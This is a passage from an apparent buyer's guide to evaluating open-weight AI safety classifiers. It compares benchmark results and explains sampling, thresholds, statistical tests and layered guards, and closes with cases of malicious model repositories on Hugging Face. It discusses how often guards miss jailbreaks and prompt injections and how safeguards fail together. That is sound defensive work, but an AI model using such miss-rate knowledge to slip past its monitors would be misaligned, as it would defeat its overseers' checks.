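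OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with its own policies on a moderation dataset it had released in 2022, and the model had an F1 score of 82.9%, compared with 38.0% in the Domyn test. The datasets differ, so the policy may not explain the whole gap. But a buyer shouldn't reject the model because of the 24.9% recall figure without trying it with a carefully written policy.

Artificial Analysis published the policy it used for gpt-oss-safeguard. The policy allows "a steamy romance scene between two consenting adults" and doesn't mention profanity, while the Domyn researchers counted both sexual content and profanity as harmful. Because of this difference in definitions, a model that followed the Artificial Analysis policy perfectly would miss many of the samples the Domyn researchers labeled harmful.

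### Artificial Analysis and GuardBench

The 2026 test by Artificial Analysis used 7,232 prompts. Of these, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, 1,699 from AI2's WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest, a hand-written set. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts with words that often appear in harmful requests, so it can expose a classifier that reacts to words alone. The main ranking averages the F1 scores from the three datasets equally, which gives each XSTest prompt about 11 times the weight of a ToxicChat prompt. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and the share of harmless prompts allowed, which are more useful to a buyer who knows whether missing harmful prompts or blocking harmless ones would be worse.

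NVIDIA was a partner in the test and publishes several of the models in it. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and its published method shows no obvious favouritism. It ran NVIDIA's models with NVIDIA's templates, and Meta's and Qwen's models in their native formats. Still, a partner can benefit from the choice of datasets and models even if the testers score every answer fairly. Publishing the prompts helps because another team can repeat the test.

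Using WildGuardTest for a third of the main score gives WildGuard an advantage, though AI2 and NVIDIA are separate organisations. According to *TRACE*, AI2 trained WildGuard on 86,759 examples from WildGuardTrain, the companion to WildGuardTest. AI2 built the two sets together, so their style and labels are likely to be similar even if they share no prompts.

GuardBench is broader, with 40 datasets compiled by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. As of October 2025, its leaderboard listed 15 models, but not Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B was first with an average F1 score of 86.4%. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places, which matches the leaderboard. IBM didn't run the benchmark, but 35 of the 40 datasets existed before GuardBench, so the prompts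 may not have been new to the models.

The GuardBench average is also more useful to some buyers than others. It combines six scores, four of them for prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. MD-Judge came second on English responses with 85.9%, but scored only 66% to 72% in the other languages and finished eleventh on average. For a company with only English-speaking customers, the English columns are a better guide than the average. For a company with customers across Europe, the other columns provide information missing from IBM's documents. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B scored 83% to 84% in all four languages, although IBM had trained it only on English.

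| Test | Material | Measure used for the main ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Domyn researchers | 79,331 English samples, mostly web fragments | Recall |
| Artificial Analysis | 7,232 prompts from three datasets | Average F1 score |
| GuardBench | 40 datasets in five languages, including responses | Average F1 score |
| Young | 1,445 English prompts, about half of them jailbreaks | Accuracy |

### Why the rankings conflict

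Different measures can reverse the order of two models. Young found that Llama Guard 3 1B was more accurate than the 8B version, at 59.9% against 48.4%. On GuardBench, the 8B version has the higher F1 score, at 78.3% against 70.8%. In Young's test, the smaller model caught 58% of harmful prompts and passed 64% of harmless ones, while the larger caught 22% and passed 97%. About 65% of the prompts were harmful, which favoured the model that flagged more. If harmful and harmless prompts counted equally, the two models would be almost level, at 61% and 60%. Young's result is therefore weak evidence that smaller guard models are better.

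Definitions of harm cause larger differences in scores. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports that a version of Llama Guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. Llama Guard's categories cover subjects such as violence and sexual content, and a jailbreak may not mention any of them. Meta offers a separate model, Prompt Guard, for detecting jailbreaks, whereas Qwen3Guard has a jailbreak category.

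The choice of test prompts probably explains much of Llama Guard's poor result in Young. Of the 800 harmful prompts from public datasets, 700 came from two collections of jailbreaks. The low score is relevant to a buyer who needs to catch jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that Llama Guard is bad at the job Meta designed it for.

False-positive rates vary just as widely. Qwen3Guard 8B wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless prompts in Young, most of which came from ordinary conversations. Mozilla.ai reports that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 13% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 81% in OR-Bench, both of which test for excessive flagging. Mozilla.ai counted the model's "controversial" label as unsafe and doesn't give the size of the model it tested. The rates aren't strictly comparable, but they show that a buyer who asks for a classifier's false-positive rate should also ask which harmless text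 the tester used.

Some researchers have tried to make definitions more consistent. *PolyGuard*, a NeurIPS 2025 dataset paper, argues that safety benchmarks often rest on ad hoc lists of risks and that one category can mean different things in different fields. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabels 32,460 samples from nine datasets under one list of 15 categories. Several language models checked the labels, and people settled difficult cases. A shared list makes results easier to compare, but it may differ from the buyer's policy, and publishers may have used the source datasets in training.

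### What happens with new prompts?

Young tested ten models in November 2025 on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

Part of every model's reported drop in accuracy comes from the new set having a smaller share of harmless prompts. The public set contains 500 harmless prompts and 800 harmful ones, while the new set contains 10 and 135. A classifier that allowed every prompt would be right on 38.5% of the public set and 6.9% of the new one, a drop of nearly 32 points with no change in its behavior.

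Counting only the harmful prompts removes this effect. Young doesn't give recall for each set, but a range can be calculated from the other figures. Qwen3Guard caught 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Only 10 of the 145 were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, a recall of 29% to 36%. The other 718 to 728 harmful prompts it caught were among the 800 public ones, a recall of 90% to 91%.

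The table gives the same calculation for seven of the models.

| Model | Reported accuracy, public | Reported accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
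| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3 are real. Llama Guard 3 8B's reported 26-point drop, however, is mostly due to the change in the mix of prompts, because the model caught roughly the same share of harmful prompts in the familiar set as in the new one. That consistency is not a reason to choose it, since it missed nearly four-fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets.

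The recalculation also changes which model looks best on new prompts. Young suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B and Llama Guard 3 1B may be better choices against new attacks because their accuracy fell least. Granite Guardian 3.3 8B caught about as many of the new harmful prompts as either of them. It also handled 88% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 66% and 64%. A small fall in accuracy isn't worth much if the model was inaccurate to begin with. (Some of Granite Guardian 3.2's errors were probably replies without a readable label, which an application could block.)

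The new set is too small to separate models with similar scores. Young gives a margin of error of about ±8 points, which can't explain Qwen3Guard's fall but could explain the gap between Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. The new prompts use attack styles that Young expected to work, so they may be harder than the average new attack.

Some of the labels are debatable too. One example in the paper is a request for ordinary safety advice about which household chemicals people should never mix. It belongs to a group of ten borderline prompts, nearly all of which Young evidently labelled as harmful. In another example, a customer wants a late refund after a death in the family. A shop may want its assistant to refuse, but a general safety classifier has no obvious reason to flag the request. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with each other, but their labels may still not match the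 classifiers' policies.

The paper's sample counts are inconsistent as well. It reports a total of 1,445 prompts, but the listed sources add up to 1,545, apparently because the total leaves out 100 harmless ones. It also gives the two jailbreak collections' sizes as 500 and 200 in one place and 401 and 299 in another. Both pairs add up to 700, so the recalculation still works, but a buyer should treat the figures as approximate.

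### Did the classifiers train on the test?

Young suggests that test prompts may have leaked into the training data but acknowledges that the results can't prove it. *Baszta* (2026) reports a confirmed case, in which the developers of a Polish safety classifier found that their training data contained 899 of the 900 items in a public test called PL-Guard. Someone had added the test because its labels were good, and nobody noticed until the developers checked the sources. They excluded PL-Guard from their results. A buyer should count such an admission in a publisher's favour, because it shows that the publisher checked for leaks, and a publisher that reports none may not have checked.

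Filtering doesn't always remove test prompts from training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard whose developers compared candidate training examples with several test sets, including one from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. After training, they still found that 21.3% of the Aegis test prompts overlapped with the training data. These included 176 word-for-word matches, not counting greetings and filler. Their check can't detect translated test prompts in the training data.

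As a rough estimate, if Qwen3Guard catches every harmful prompt it has memorised and a third of the rest, memorising 21% of the public prompts would give it a recall of about 48% on them. For leakage to explain its 90% recall, it would have to have memorised about 85%. The Polish case shows that this is possible, but there is no direct evidence that it happened to Qwen3Guard.

Narrow training could produce the same drop in scores without any leaked prompts. If most of the training examples resemble well-known public jailbreaks, a classifier may learn to recognize those jailbreaks and miss other kinds of attack. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) treats this as a form of contamination in which the training data shares the test's patterns rather than its individual items. Searching the training data for copies of test prompts can't detect it, and keeping the test secret doesn't help if its prompts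 are new but written in a familiar style.

A third possibility is that the test and the classifier define harm differently. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a prompt-injection detector from the company ProtectAI had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data and a score of zero on JBB-Behaviors, a set that the paper describes as unseen. JBB-Behaviors contains requests for harmful content, which a prompt-injection detector isn't designed to flag. Fomin also found that the detector caught none of the harmful requests. The score of zero is therefore better evidence that the test was unsuitable than that the detector had memorised public data, as the paper concludes. The detector did have a real weakness, since it caught only 8% of the attacks that Fomin had taken from datasets of injected instructions in emails, documents and similar material.

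A buyer needs to know which explanation applies because the remedies differ. If test prompts leaked, the published score is inflated and the buyer needs a new test. If the training was too narrow, training the classifier on more varied examples may improve it. If the definitions differ, the buyer may need another classifier.

### Testing on datasets held out of training

Fomin, a researcher at the security company Zenity, measured the effect of narrow training directly. Researchers often combine several datasets, train a classifier on most of the items and test it on the rest, so the test items are new to the classifier but come from the same sources as its training examples. Fomin instead trained on all the datasets except one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

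The collection contained 18 datasets and about 105,000 samples. With the usual method, the AUC was 0.996, so the classifier ranked an attack below a harmless text in 0.4% of pairs. When Fomin held out whole datasets, the AUC fell to 0.912, so 8.8% of pairs were in the wrong order. Accuracy fell by 1 point on one dataset and by 25 points on another, from 94.5% to 69.1%.

One likely reason is that a classifier can learn to recognise the dataset instead of the attack. Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless texts. If every company email in the training data is harmless, a classifier can do well by learning that emails are safe. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset each text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. These datasets don't explain the whole problem, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that mixed harmful and harmless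 texts. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried improved the results by more than 0.7 points.

These figures come from classifiers that Fomin trained on the internal activity of general language models, not from guards that a buyer can download, so a buyer can't correct a guard's published score by subtracting 8 points. The experiment shows that a classifier can lose a lot of accuracy on a new dataset even when the original test contained no training items. Some of the loss may come from differences in how the datasets define an attack.

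*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, another 2026 study, tested Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and a fourth open-weight guard on six recent threats that were new to them, using each model's official template. The researchers also measured how often the models blocked harmless traffic. This design is better for judging how a guard copes with change, but the comparison with the researchers' own guard is uneven because they keep updating it with examples of new threats.

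### Using scores to make a shortlist

A very low score can rule out a classifier if the test matches its purpose and the testers used the right template. PoliteGuard's 16% recall on HarmBench, for example, is a good reason not to use it to catch harmful requests. A high score is less informative, especially on an old public dataset. Differences of a few points between leading models shouldn't affect the choice, because a different weighting or threshold could easily reverse them.

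A buyer should also check what a benchmark left out. The Domyn researchers removed privacy violations and financial crime from their data, so the bank can't use results on their 79,331 samples to judge how well a classifier would stop an answer that lists a stranger's payments. Artificial Analysis and Young tested only prompts, so their results don't cover the bank's output check either. GuardBench is the best starting point of the four for that check because it scores responses. None of the four reports a score for detecting people who sell cheats, so they are even less useful to the gaming forum.

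## How should an organisation test candidates on its own traffic?

An organisation should decide what it wants flagged, label a sample of its own messages, and run every candidate on that sample before choosing a threshold. The best classifier should then run alongside the live product for a few weeks without blocking anything. Most of the effort goes into labelling, which needs people who know the product.

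Testing on the organisation's own traffic is worthwhile because a classifier can perform very differently on different kinds of text. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 2.4% of the harmless prompts in one dataset and 35.3% of the harmless responses in another. Two classifiers can also differ widely on the same text. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested detectors on documents that a chatbot looks up to answer questions. Meta's Prompt Guard 86M caught 90% of attacks and a detector from ProtectAI caught 89%, but Prompt Guard wrongly flagged 69% of the harmless documents, many of them ordinary how-to text, while ProtectAI's detector wrongly flagged 7%.

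### Write the policy first

The bank needs a written policy before anyone labels a message, even if it later chooses a classifier with fixed categories. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and a few short examples close to the boundary. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best for that model. The guide also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", which cause trouble for human labellers too. The gaming forum's rule against selling cheats, for example, should specify whether it applies to a joke about aimbots or a news story about a seller who was caught.

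The policy should also specify whether each verdict counts as a flag or a pass. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a defence that could allow a message, deny it or refer it to a person. Counting referrals as flags gave a recall of 94.77% and a false-positive rate of 11.70%, while counting them as passes gave 0.80% and 1.51% on the same run. The defence sent 68.5% of the traffic to a reviewer, which neither pair of figures shows. A bank considering Qwen3Guard should likewise decide how to count the model's "controversial" label before seeing any results.

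### Sample and label real traffic

A random sample shows how much traffic is harmful and what ordinary harmless messages look like, but it contains few harmful messages. If 1% of messages are harmful, the bank would have to label about 30,000 to find 300. It can save work by running all the candidates on a large batch and labelling a larger share of the messages that at least one candidate flags, but it must also label some that none flags.

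Suppose the bank runs four candidates on a million stored messages, and at least one candidate flags 20,000 of them. Staff label 1,000 of the flagged messages and find 300 harmful, which suggests about 6,000 in the whole flagged group. They also label 2,000 of the 980,000 unflagged messages and find 4 harmful, which suggests about 1,960 more. About a quarter of the harmful messages would therefore have got past all four candidates, though the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 46% because the estimate relies on only four harmful messages from the unflagged group. Staff would not have found these misses if they had labelled only flagged messages. To calculate recall, the bank has to count each labelled message from the flagged group as 20 messages and each one from the unflagged group as 490.

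Two people should label each message without seeing each other's labels or any classifier's verdict. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, checked 200 supposedly harmless prompts this way, and the two labellers agreed on 199. Agreement will probably be lower on messy real messages. Some labels will also be wrong. *GLiGuard* examined a selection of its classifier's errors and attributed a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels. The bank should therefore reread messages where the candidates disagree with the label, and also some where they agree, because otherwise every correction will favour the classifiers.

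People should set the final labels, though a large language model can sort messages for them. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) compared an automated grader with a person on 618 responses, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge. The grader identified only 69% of the responses that the person considered harmful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. If the bank used a Qwen model to label its sample, Qwen3Guard could look better than it is.

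### How many messages are enough?

Even a perfect score on a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose a classifier catches all 300 harmful messages in a test. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A miss rate of about 1% is therefore still just consistent with the result at 95% confidence. In general, if there are no misses among n harmful messages, the upper limit is:

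highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The limit applies separately to each kind of harm. If the 300 messages cover ten kinds equally, each kind has only 30, and catching all 30 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 9.5% for that kind. The formula also assumes that the messages are independent, so thirty versions of the same scam provide less evidence than thirty different scams.

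If a classifier catches 240 of 300 harmful messages, its recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many harmful messages.

Measuring false alarms takes a large sample but relatively little labelling. To measure a false-positive rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, the bank needs about 9,500 harmless messages. It can run the classifier on a random sample of about that size and label only the messages the classifier flags, probably a few hundred at most. When harm is rare, nearly all the unflagged messages are harmless, so the bank can use the sample size in place of the number of harmless messages when it calculates the rate.

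### Add hard cases that nobody has published

Past traffic may not contain the attacks the bank fears most, and a new product has no past traffic, so the bank's staff should also write their own cases, including harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. For the output check, they might pair an answer that lists a stranger's payments with one that lists payments from the customer's own joint account. The forum's test cases could include a post asking how to report someone who sells aimbots.

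The test cases should stay private, because publishers may train on anything public. They should also include enough harmless messages. Red Hat warns that a program that blocks every message would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful prompts.

Staff-written cases can't replace real traffic. One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 score above 98% on prompts held back from its own dataset but wrongly flagged about a third of harmless, security-related prompts from outside sources. When they added handwritten harmless lookalikes to the training data, false alarms nearly disappeared on similar handwritten prompts, but most remained on the outside prompts. The bank should report results on staff-written cases separately from results on real messages. It should also keep all variants of a case together when it splits the data, as Shire and Kim did, so that it doesn't test a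 classifier on near-copies of the messages it used to set the threshold.

### Run each model as it will run in production

The bank should test each candidate with the template in its documentation and use the exact files it plans to deploy, including any quantised copy, because compression can make a model better or worse. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) tested compressed versions of six general language models and found that stable quality scores didn't reliably show that safe behaviour had survived. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) reports that, in Meta's own tests, the 4-bit version did better in English than the version it came from, at about a seventh of the size.

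The bank should also run the test set twice, with requests batched as they will be in production. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of a general model's responses changed when they reran identical prompts, even with random sampling turned off. They traced the changes to how the software batched the prompts. A guard that writes a single word should vary less than a chatbot that writes paragraphs, but verdicts near the threshold could still change.

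Open tools can do much of the routine work. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, whose catalogue is *Guardrails*, gives developers one interface for many open-weight and hosted classifiers, so switching candidates takes little new code. EvalHub, an open-source evaluation platform, can run guardrails on a labelled dataset. The user specifies which column contains the prompts and which labels mean "block" or "allow", and EvalHub reports precision, recall, errors and response times.

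Red Hat's example shows why the median response time isn't enough. A prompt-injection classifier based on DeBERTa had a median time of 45 milliseconds on a laptop, but the slowest 5% of checks took at least 294 milliseconds. The classifier caught 82% of the attacks and allowed 98% of the harmless prompts. One of the datasets in that built-in test is also among the public sources in Young, so a publisher could easily have trained on it. Such a test can show whether the setup works, but the bank should choose a classifier using its own messages.

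### How many flags will be right?

The rarer harm is, the lower a classifier's precision. The exact relationship is:

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In the Domyn researchers' *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Qwen Guard had a false-positive rate of 46%, which can be calculated from its recall and precision. The model caught 84.0% of the 43,393 harmful samples (its recall), or 36,437. These correct flags were 68.8% of all its flags (its precision), so it must have raised about 52,970 flags, including about 16,530 on harmless samples. There were 35,938 harmless samples, so it wrongly flagged 46% of them. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of 7.2% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

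Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. Qwen Guard would catch 84 of them and wrongly flag about 4,550 harmless messages, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, would be 1.8%. gpt-oss-safeguard would catch 25 and wrongly flag about 710, for a precision of 3.4%. On the benchmark, where more than half the samples are harmful, precision was 69% for Qwen Guard and 81% for gpt-oss-safeguard.

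Real traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms, because about 79% of the benchmark's harmless samples scored between 0.3 and 0.5 for toxicity, just under the cut-off for harmful. On the more ordinary harmless prompts in Young, a larger version of Qwen3Guard had a false-positive rate of 8.8%. The table applies the formula to both tests and to PolyGuard-8B, one of the better-balanced guards in *TRACE*.

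| Classifier and test | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 1% is harmful | Precision if 10% is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard 4B, Domyn researchers | 84.0% | 46.0% | 1.8% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, Domyn researchers | 24.9% | 7.2% | 3.4% | 28% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Young | 82.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 51% |
| PolyGuard-8B, *TRACE* | 90.4% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 52% |

If 1% of messages are harmful, more than nine in ten flags are wrong in every row. At that rate, a classifier with 84% recall could wrongly flag at most 0.85% of harmless messages and still have half its flags be right. Lower precision may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second automatic check, but would be much harder to accept if every flag blocked a customer.

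### Choose the threshold from the costs

The bank should divide its labelled messages into two samples, choose the threshold on one, and measure the final results on the other. A threshold will look slightly too good on the sample used to choose it. If possible, the second sample should be more recent and come from different customers.

A threshold also doesn't transfer from one version of a model to another. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa detector five times, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold with the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Comparing candidates at their default settings could also eliminate a good model that only needed a different threshold. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard had the best average score on a measure that covers all possible thresholds, but three other guards had better overall F1 scores.

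The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the bank handles 100,000 messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. It estimates that a missed harmful message costs $40 on average, since most do no damage and a few do a lot, and that a false alarm costs $1 in staff time and annoyance. For each threshold, the daily cost is $40 times the number of misses plus $1 times the number of false alarms. With invented but plausible error rates, the results are:

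| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.5% | 300 | 495 | $12,495 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 2% | 180 | 1,980 | $9,180 |
| 0.3 | 90% | 6% | 100 | 5,940 | $9,940 |

The middle threshold is the cheapest. Lowering it to 0.3 would catch 80 more harmful messages but add 3,960 false alarms, which would be worthwhile only if a miss cost more than about 50 times as much as a false alarm. If a miss cost $100, 0.3 would be the best of the three. If a miss still cost $40 but only 200 of the 100,000 messages were harmful, 0.8 would be best.

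The same reasoning changes the verdict on the looser rule that Istanbul's water utility tried with its copy of Qwen3Guard. In the utility's test, the rule added about one false alarm for each extra harmful message it caught. If only 1% of traffic were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, it would add about 135 false alarms for each one.

If a score of 0.10 means a 10% chance of harm, the bank can calculate its threshold directly. It flags any message whose score exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss, which here is 1/41, or 0.024. Few buyers can rely on this. *Safety Reconstructed* found that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were among the strongest classifiers but did worse on measures of how well their scores matched real probabilities. Counting mistakes at several thresholds doesn't require scores to match probabilities.

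Sometimes no threshold is good enough. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three kinds of detector, and none combined an F1 score of at least 95% with a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the outside prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that the prompt-injection detectors it tested scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly safe. Lowering the threshold slightly would catch few of those attacks, so a buyer with this problem needs a different classifier or further training.

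### Is one candidate really better?

Two candidates that have judged the same messages can be compared with McNemar's test, which ignores every message that both got right or both got wrong. If b is the number of messages that only the first model got right, and c is the number that only the second got right, the statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the models were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

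Suppose that in a test on 300 harmful messages, model A catches 30 that model B misses, and B catches 15 that A misses. McNemar's statistic is 15² / 45, or 5.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation for A's lead. If A alone caught 60 and B alone caught 45, the statistic would be 15² / 105, or 2.1. A would still lead by 15 messages, but the models would disagree so often that the lead could easily be luck. Overall recall doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the gap is 5 percentage points in both.

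When b + c is below about 25, an exact version of the test is safer. It calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Alotaibi and Ahmed used it to test whether one safeguard made a difference. Of the attack attempts whose outcome differed, 43 succeeded only without the safeguard and 15 only with it. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 3 times in 10,000.

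The bank should run the test separately on harmful and harmless messages, because a model can win on the harmful ones by flagging more of everything. It should also demand stronger evidence when it compares many models. Young compared ten, which makes 45 pairs, and divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 45. Four candidates make six pairs, so the statistic has to exceed about 7.0 instead of 3.84, and Model A's 5.0 would not be enough.

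### When does a second model help?

A second model helps if it catches harmful messages that the first one misses. If the models miss shares m₁ and m₂ of harmful messages, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose each model misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the share missed by both models is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If ρ is 0.5, that share rises to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 12%. Adding the second model then removes only 40% of the first model's misses, compared with 80% when the misses are unrelated.

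The same formula applies to false alarms, with false-positive rates in place of miss rates. The table shows a hypothetical case with 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and two models that each wrongly flag 2% of the harmless ones.

| Rule | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 80 caught, 198 false alarms | 80 caught, 198 false alarms |
| Flag if either model flags | 96 caught, 392 false alarms | 88 caught, 295 false alarms |
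| Flag only if both models flag | 64 caught, 4 false alarms | 72 caught, 101 false alarms |

In both columns, the either-model rule raises about 12 extra false alarms for each extra harmful message it catches. Before paying for a second model, the bank should test the first model alone, with its threshold lowered until it raises as many false alarms as the two models together. If it also catches as many harmful messages, the second model adds cost without improving detection.

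Requiring both models to agree suits a buyer whose main problem is false alarms. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested five general language models on finding attacks in security logs. Most false alarms came from only one or two of the five, so requiring a majority would have removed them. But *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting injected instructions aimed at web agents, points out that majority voting also catches fewer attacks than letting any single detector raise a flag.

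Measurements of overlap between real classifiers vary a lot. They often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two classifiers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), kappa was 0.66 for Llama Guard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) used WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 to judge whether a chatbot had refused harmful requests, and the two classifiers agreed on 186 of 200 responses, for a kappa of 0.84. A buyer can't put these numbers into the formula because kappa also counts agreement on correct verdicts, so two perfect classifiers would have a kappa of 1 even though they shared no errors.

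Assuming a correlation of 0 between classifiers' mistakes is probably too optimistic. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 general language models and found that the more accurate ones tended to make the same mistakes, even if they had different developers and architectures. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately, including one guard classifier, and recorded which harmful requests got through each. For the 15 pairs without the guard classifier, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, so much of the overlap probably arose because some requests succeed more easily than others, whatever the safeguard. Pairs that included the guard classifier had correlations of at most 0.11, mainly because it blocked almost everything. As the study had only one guard classifier, it can't show how much the mistakes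 of two downloaded guards would overlap.

The bank can use its own test set to measure how often two models miss the same harmful messages. If each model misses 60 of 300 harmful messages and 36 of those are missed by both, the joint miss rate is 12% and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. The bank should also test the two models running together as one system. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate measurements that their full set of safeguards would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83% when they ran it.

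### Run the winner without blocking

For the last test, the bank runs the chosen classifier on live messages and records its verdicts but doesn't act on them. This can expose problems that no stored sample contains. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an automated observer that checks an AI agent's work for faults. On the observer's first day in production, a rule meant to catch repeated filler text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources legitimately shared, a false alarm that would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the observer then ran for 26 days without raising a flag.

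A trial with few or no flags is good evidence that false alarms are rare, but it could also mean that the classifier has stopped working. The bank should therefore send through a few known harmful messages to confirm that the system records them. Its staff should also label a sample of flagged and unflagged messages every week, and check response times at the busiest hour. The trial should include a payday and the end of a month, when customers may ask different questions. The bank should decide beforehand what results would make it abandon the launch.

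A trial like this can't show how customers will react to a blocked message, so the bank could start by blocking messages for a small share of them. It should also keep watching for changes in its traffic. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a way to detect them with four classifiers, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. After the traffic changed, the method raised an alarm in 91.5% of trials. It also raised one in 5.6% of matching trials with no change. An alarm doesn't prove the classifier has become less accurate, but it is a good reason to label a fresh sample and measure again.

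## How can a buyer check that the files are genuine and safe to load?

In May 2026 a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight classifier that finds personal data in text, reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. Its repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The card differed only in telling users to run a script. On Windows machines, that script downloaded malware that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

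The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns. An attacker can raise a download count by writing a program that downloads the same file repeatedly. High counts are therefore poor evidence that a repository is genuine, especially a new one. The model card was also poor evidence, because everything accurate in it described OpenAI's model.

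A buyer needs to confirm that the files are the ones the publisher released and that loading them won't run untrusted code. Most controls help with only one of these. Checking the account name could have protected a buyer from the fake Privacy Filter, but checking only that the download was complete would not have, because the malware would have downloaded intact.

### How loading a model can run code

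The danger in loading a classifier comes from the format that holds its parameters, the files that arrive with them and the software that reads them. The parameters themselves are only numbers, which are harmless to read.

Many older models use Python's pickle format, often in files ending in `.bin`, `.pt` or `.pth`. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and those instructions can call functions on the machine, so opening an untrusted file amounts to running an untrusted program. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a March 2026 repository that supposedly held a Qwen2 language model. It contained only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, which gave an attacker remote control of the machine that opened it. The repository had 108 downloads in three days. Even the smallest Qwen2 model takes up hundreds of megabytes, so a buyer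 could have spotted the fake from the file list.

With `trust_remote_code` switched on, the loading library also runs Python files from the repository, and it does so before reading any parameters.

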